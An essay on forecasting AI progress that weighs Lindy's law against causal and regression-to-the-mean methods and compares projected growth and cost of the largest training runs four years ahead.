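In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for unexplained trends. The law assumes that we are observing a trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that has run for 7 years will end within the next 2 only if we are now in the last two ninths of its life. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%, which is the figure he gives for AI.

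The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander uses 2019, the year most people say rapid scaling started. With a 2017 start, the rule gives an 18% chance that the trend ends within two years. The chance is 50% for the faster growth in capability since 2024, which is only about two years old, and about 67% for the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. The rule therefore gives fairly high odds that AI will keep improving, but low odds that it will do so at the latest rate.

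Critics reply that extrapolating a trend without a causal explanation is no evidence that it will continue. For example, suppose Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold each year for three years. The rule gives that growth an even chance of lasting another three years, which would bring revenue to $65 trillion a year, more than half of the world's current output. The past trend alone isn't enough reason to believe this forecast, because the rule ignores the size of the world economy.

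The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to notice one once it has become impressive. BRIC funds, for example, started only after BRIC shares had made much of their gain.

Alexander would accept some of this. He recommends the rule only for people with no better information, and says the best way to predict a trend is to understand what drives it. He asks anyone who says AI will stop short of some level to either offer a model of why or explain why the rule doesn't apply. That seems fair, but anyone whose extrapolation exceeds the size of the world economy should give an explanation too.

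A trend can be evidence even without a model of its causes, because trends of the same kind can have a track record. The critics therefore go too far when they call a trend no evidence at all. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs without modelling causes, yet they could estimate in advance roughly how large their errors would be. The track record supports extrapolating costs much better than it supports extrapolating national booms.

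Another argument for extrapolating AI trends is that new sources of progress often replace exhausted ones, as post-training did when OpenAI cut back on pre-training for GPT-5. But the next method may not arrive before the last one runs out, and several years without progress would break the trend.

### Training compute four years ahead

Extrapolating a trend and forecasting from the factors behind it can give very different numbers for how much the compute in the largest training runs will grow in four years. Extrapolating growth of 5 times a year gives 5⁴, or 625-fold growth. A forecaster who looks at the factors might assume 5 times a year for two years, while companies finish the data centres they are already building, and then 2.5 times a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing now. That gives 5² × 2.5², or about 156-fold growth.

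Regression to the mean needs a coefficient and an average. With a coefficient of 0.33 and an assumed average of 1.4 times a year, the forecast growth rate is

1.4^0.67 × 5^0.33 ≈ 2.13 times a year

or about 21-fold in four years. The last column below shows what a run that costs $490 million today would cost after that much growth, if a dollar keeps buying 49% more performance each year.

| Method | Growth in four years | Cost of the run |
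|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 625× | $62 billion |
| Factors, with a slowdown after two years | 156× | $16 billion |
| Regression to the mean | 21× | $2 billion |

We can judge the forecasts partly by their costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a $2 billion run in 2030 looks low unless companies cut their spending or move most of it away from large runs. A $62 billion run would cost more than OpenAI's compute commitment for all of 2026, about $50 billion, and would be hard to finance unless revenue keeps multiplying.

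The factor forecast seems the best supported for the first two years because the sites are already under construction. Its weak point is the sudden slowdown it assumes afterwards. If growth fell only to 3.6 times a year, as Epoch AI's rates imply once training runs stop getting longer, the four-year total would be 324 times. If growth had already slowed to 2.5 times a year, the total would be 39 times.

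In the regression forecast, the assumed average matters more than anything known about AI. The coefficient stays at 0.33 in every row here.

| Assumed average, times a year | Where such a rate occurs | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | Income per head in rich countries | 9× |
| 1.4 | Moore's law | 21× |
| 2.5 | Recent AI chip sales | 98× |
| 4 | Anthropic's spending on compute | 344× |

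Doubling the assumed average multiplies the forecast by 6.4, whereas doubling AI's own past growth multiplies it by only 2.5. Varying the coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, the range Pritchett and Summers found for countries, moves the forecast in the second row only between 11 and 29. Each of the four rates used as an average actually comes from a single trend that somebody picked, because there is no agreement on which trends belong in the reference class.

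The choice of time scale matters here too. Pritchett and Summers estimated their coefficient for whole decades, and the calculation above applies it once to a four-year period. If a year of AI growth is treated as equivalent to a decade or more of a country's, the coefficient applies every year, and the excess fades almost completely by the fourth year. The forecast with an average of 1.4 then drops from 21-fold to about 7-fold.
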